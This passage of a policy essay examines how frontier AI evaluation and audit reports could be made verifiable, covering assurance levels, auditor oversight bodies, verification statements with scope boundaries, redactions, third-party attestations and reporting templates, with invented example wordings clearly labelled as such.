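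The level of assurance is one of four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At this level the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the organisation. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter's summary of the proposal, explains that an AAL-2 audit should reveal negligence, gaps between a company's policies and its behaviour, and cherry-picked results. Under the proposal, the companies closest to the state of the art should aim for AAL-2 soon.

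AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require the auditor to take even less on trust, but neither is feasible yet. AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception, and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes the assurance it would give as "treaty-grade". Brundage and colleagues want research funding and early trials to make both levels practical.

A short label can be informative. If a developer announces an AAL-1 audit, readers who know the scale will understand that the auditor mostly took the company's word. But a label is also easy to quote on its own, and "Audited to AAL-2" does not show whether the auditor found the company's practices good or poor, just as a certificate's logo does not show what the certificate covers.

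Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the PCAOB in the United States, to stop auditing from becoming a "checkbox exercise". The body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. A separate programme would accredit auditors, with different tiers and specialities. They also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality.

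If AI companies help to fund those assessments, the assessors will depend on the companies, which is the same kind of dependence they are supposed to detect. Such dependence is hard to avoid, even for Brundage's own institute, AVERI. It promotes standards for audits and doesn't plan to perform audits itself, which removes one conflict of interest. But The Decoder reports that its funders include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers. Brundage considers the employees' support a sign that insiders want more accountability.

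An overseer can check a report only if the auditor's records survive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses contracts that would let evaluators work inside a developer, and suggests rules on who stores, reviews or deletes their notes, or holds them in escrow. It warns that giving the developer too much control over the notes could undermine the evaluator's independence. Such control could also keep an overseer from checking the report a year later, because the company under audit might hold the only full set of notes.

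### A statement with boundaries

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that most American proposals focus on the largest developers and on catastrophes, while companies and public bodies in every sector are using AI and need evidence about their own use of it. Several of them work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from a larger market for evaluations. But the gap they describe is real, because a test of a model's knowledge of viruses will not help a hospital decide whether to use the same model to sort referrals.

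The proposal would require a public statement for every evaluation, with sections on its boundary, overall result and limitations. The boundary section, which is the most useful, would cover the version of the system, its permitted and excluded uses, the people it affects, the data and tools it depends on, and whatever the verifier did not review. Findings would apply only within that boundary. A verifier who had tested a recruitment tool in a bank could not let the vendor advertise the result to hospitals, and an update to the underlying model would require a new review.

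The verifier would also record a plan before testing begins, stating the question, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. Later changes would need a written reason, and the report would separate the planned tests from anything the verifier explored afterwards. This would make it harder to choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable finding. A company that withholds data would then risk a published statement that the verifier could not reach a conclusion. Without that option, a verifier with gaps in the evidence may end up giving a weak pass. KPMG's specimen card for ExampleChat shows a milder version of the problem, since leaving one area untested had no effect on the headline score.

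The full report would link each conclusion to its evidence and explain uncertainty and conflicting results. The company under review and the body that licenses verifiers would receive it. But the public statement's listed sections do not include the verifier's reasoning. A patient or job applicant would learn where the finding applies and what its limits are, but might not learn why the verifier reached it.

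### Why developers might be right to withhold detail

All these proposals make developers and evaluators publish more, and there are serious reasons to be careful about that.

The most obvious danger is that a report helps someone cause harm. To test whether a model can assist with a weapon, evaluators may need detailed questions and answers about making one. The Canadian institute warns that a complete account of attacks on a model's safeguards would be a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Individually harmless details can also be dangerous in combination, so an author has to consider what a skilled reader could infer from all of them. Even the item on what was not tested, which readers need to judge a result, could point an attacker to an unexamined weakness.

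Publishing the test can also ruin it through contamination, when later models train on its questions. Removing the published questions from the training data is not enough, because developers can use them to generate similar ones and train on those. The Canadian institute therefore thinks evaluators must hold back a large share of each test set. An organisation that has spent a year writing questions with virologists has good reason not to publish them.

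Trade secrets are another obstacle to disclosure. Reed and colleagues accept that the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance may be commercially valuable as well as useful to attackers. McCandlish gave similar commercial and safety reasons for the redactions in METR's November study.

These are good arguments, but they justify withholding less than developers sometimes imply. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many questions a test had, how often two markers agreed, how many days the evaluator worked or who paid. Most of STREAM's criteria cover information of this kind. Reed and colleagues stress three omissions. Secrecy could explain two of them, the missing sample questions and the thin accounts of elicitation. It is a weaker excuse for the third, the failure to disclose what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. More likely, the developer had not decided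 this in advance. They acknowledge that companies may have sound reasons to weigh evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indicative set of results that the company remains free to revise.

Authors can also reduce the risk without omitting an item. STREAM gives credit for a sample question with the pathogen and key steps blacked out, as long as a reader can still judge how hard it is. Publishing one question from Anthropic's set of 33 would have exposed 3 per cent of the test. If even that is too much, the Canadian institute suggests describing how the test was built and checked, or writing an artificial example.

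### Fuller versions for regulators

The most common proposal is to write several versions of the same report for different readers. The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers who need to fix the problem. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, and would give outsiders a summary or a redacted copy.

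Kalkar and colleagues propose the most elaborate scheme, which gives different recipients different information. The licensing body would get everything, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. A hospital that uses a developer's model would learn how the model performs at the hospital without seeing the developer's secrets. Standard-setters and policymakers would get anonymous, combined results from many evaluations, which could show how often a certain kind of failure recurs.

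Separate full and public versions of a report solve the problem of dangerous detail fairly well, because officials can read material that should not be online, such as a test question about a virus. They do little for everyone else. If the public version is bland, an independent scientist still cannot find the error in the test, which Reed and colleagues had to be able to do to make their point about o3. The arrangement also needs a regulator with enough expert staff to read the full reports and notice when a summary is too favorable. Somebody has to decide who counts as trusted, and if that means the institutes that already run the tests, Adan and colleagues' complaint applies again.

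### A reason for each redaction

Another remedy is to let developers cut passages but require them to explain every cut, as the three state laws on frontier AI already do. A reader who sees "we removed two pages on how evaluators bypassed the safeguards" can at least tell that the tests took place and that the evaluators succeeded, which a silent omission would hide.

The explanation for withholding text can become boilerplate as easily as the report did. For example, "Withheld to protect trade secrets and public safety" could be applied to any passage in any document. METR found that some of the cuts to its November study were hard to describe without revealing the removed text, so a more detailed explanation may not be possible.

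A published reason is also of limited use if nobody can overrule it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that confidentiality should never give a company discretion to suppress material findings. They propose an arbitration authority with binding powers for disputes over what a verifier may see, and a panel of other verifiers for disputes over findings. But they say that protecting proprietary information in published findings needs more research, so it is still unsettled who would decide whether a particular line can be published.

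### Someone to vouch for the summary

Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a sensitive detail and still get credit if it has shown the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. How much this helps depends on what the statement contains.

> **Invented example, bland version.** We reviewed the information that the developer withheld from this report and are satisfied that its approach was appropriate.

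> **Invented example, specific version.** We read all 40 questions in the virology test and the prompts used with the 2 April build. The questions match the description in the report. The prompts were weaker than ours would have been, so the published score of 61 per cent is probably too low. The developer withheld the score from a second test for security reasons. We agree that the questions should stay secret, but we think the developer could safely publish the score.

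Reed and colleagues counted a withheld element as reported if a third party provided an attestation, and did not describe a test of how informative the attestation had to be. A boilerplate attestation might well be enough, so the transfer test has to apply to the attestation too.

STREAM's mechanism covers particular details rather than the balance of the whole report. Someone could confirm every withheld fact in a card that has a favorable headline but puts its worst results in an appendix, as the Simula researchers thought Anthropic had come close to doing in June. A broader attestation would have an auditor compare the full report with the public summary and state whether the summary is fair. The auditor would need to see everything, including results that the developer never planned to mention. "Fair" also has no agreed meaning here, so two auditors could disagree about the same summary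 in good faith. If the developer picks and pays the auditor, the incentives that weaken audits would also weaken the attestation.

This remedy probably helps ordinary readers the most, because it gives them an informed opinion on material they cannot see. METR's right to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions is an early version of it.

### Forms and free judgement

| Proposal | Does the author have to give a reason for the judgement? | Who could check the answers? |
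|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes, including the evidence that would have changed it | Any reader, for completeness; an independent party, for withheld details |
| AEF-1 | No; its conditions concern how the evaluator worked | None of its conditions provides for a checker |
| The network's guidance | No; interpretation is outside its scope | Other evaluators, using the documented method |
| The Canadian institute's post | No; the evaluator explains the limits of the results | Other evaluators, by repeating the test where they can |
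| Brundage and colleagues' audit report | Yes, in a section on reasoning | The proposed body that oversees auditors |
| Kalkar and colleagues' statement | In the full report, but not in a listed section of the public one | The licensing body, and a panel if there is a dispute |

A form with fixed fields makes omissions easy to see. If the space for human scores is empty, even a reader who knows nothing about virology can ask why. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the fields hard to fill with uninformative answers. They replaced questions like "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with questions about what expertise the test's writers had and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers.

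Fields that call for judgement are harder to protect from boilerplate. STREAM's criterion on what would have changed the developer's mind is probably the most valuable of its 28 criteria. Here are two ways to answer it for K-2.

This is an invented example of formulaic wording: "We would have reached a different conclusion if the overall balance of evidence had indicated a materially higher level of risk."

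An invented example of specific wording is "We would have delayed the release if the whole confidence interval had been above 20 points, or if Tarn's graders had found any plan that corrected an error in the published method."

A careful scorer will give a formulaic answer no credit because it contains no concrete condition. If nobody scores the report, the answer will pass because the field is filled in.

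An evaluator with no template can write about what matters most, as METR did when it published three different time horizons for Sol and explained why it trusted none of them, which no form would have had a row for. But a less careful evaluator can use the same freedom to write that testing was extensive and the results were reassuring. The Canadian institute warns that rigid templates encourage gaming, though it expects evaluators to use templates more. Participants in a discussion summarised by the UK AI Security Institute had not settled how flexible templates should be.

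Brundage and colleagues' design sets fixed headings and a standard process but lets auditors choose their methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected. Key audit matters also combined a required structure with free wording, but British auditors developed standard paragraphs within a few years. A section headed "Reasoning" is likely to become standardized too, unless it has to contain something that changes from one audit to the next. The network's log of changes to a test meets that requirement, as does a condition for changing the verdict if the auditor has to name a result from that year's tests.

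Checking is the least developed part of the proposals. STREAM is the only one with published scores, and an outsider who scores a report can see whether it includes a confidence interval but needs the underlying data to tell whether the interval is right. The bodies proposed by Brundage and colleagues and by Kalkar and colleagues could demand that data, but neither body exists yet, and Kalkar and colleagues admit that much of the knowledge needed to design such a system is also missing.

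Once an overseer exists, its powers will matter as much as its access. It would need a rule that lets it send back a report that is true but uninformative, and enough old reports on file to spot reused paragraphs.
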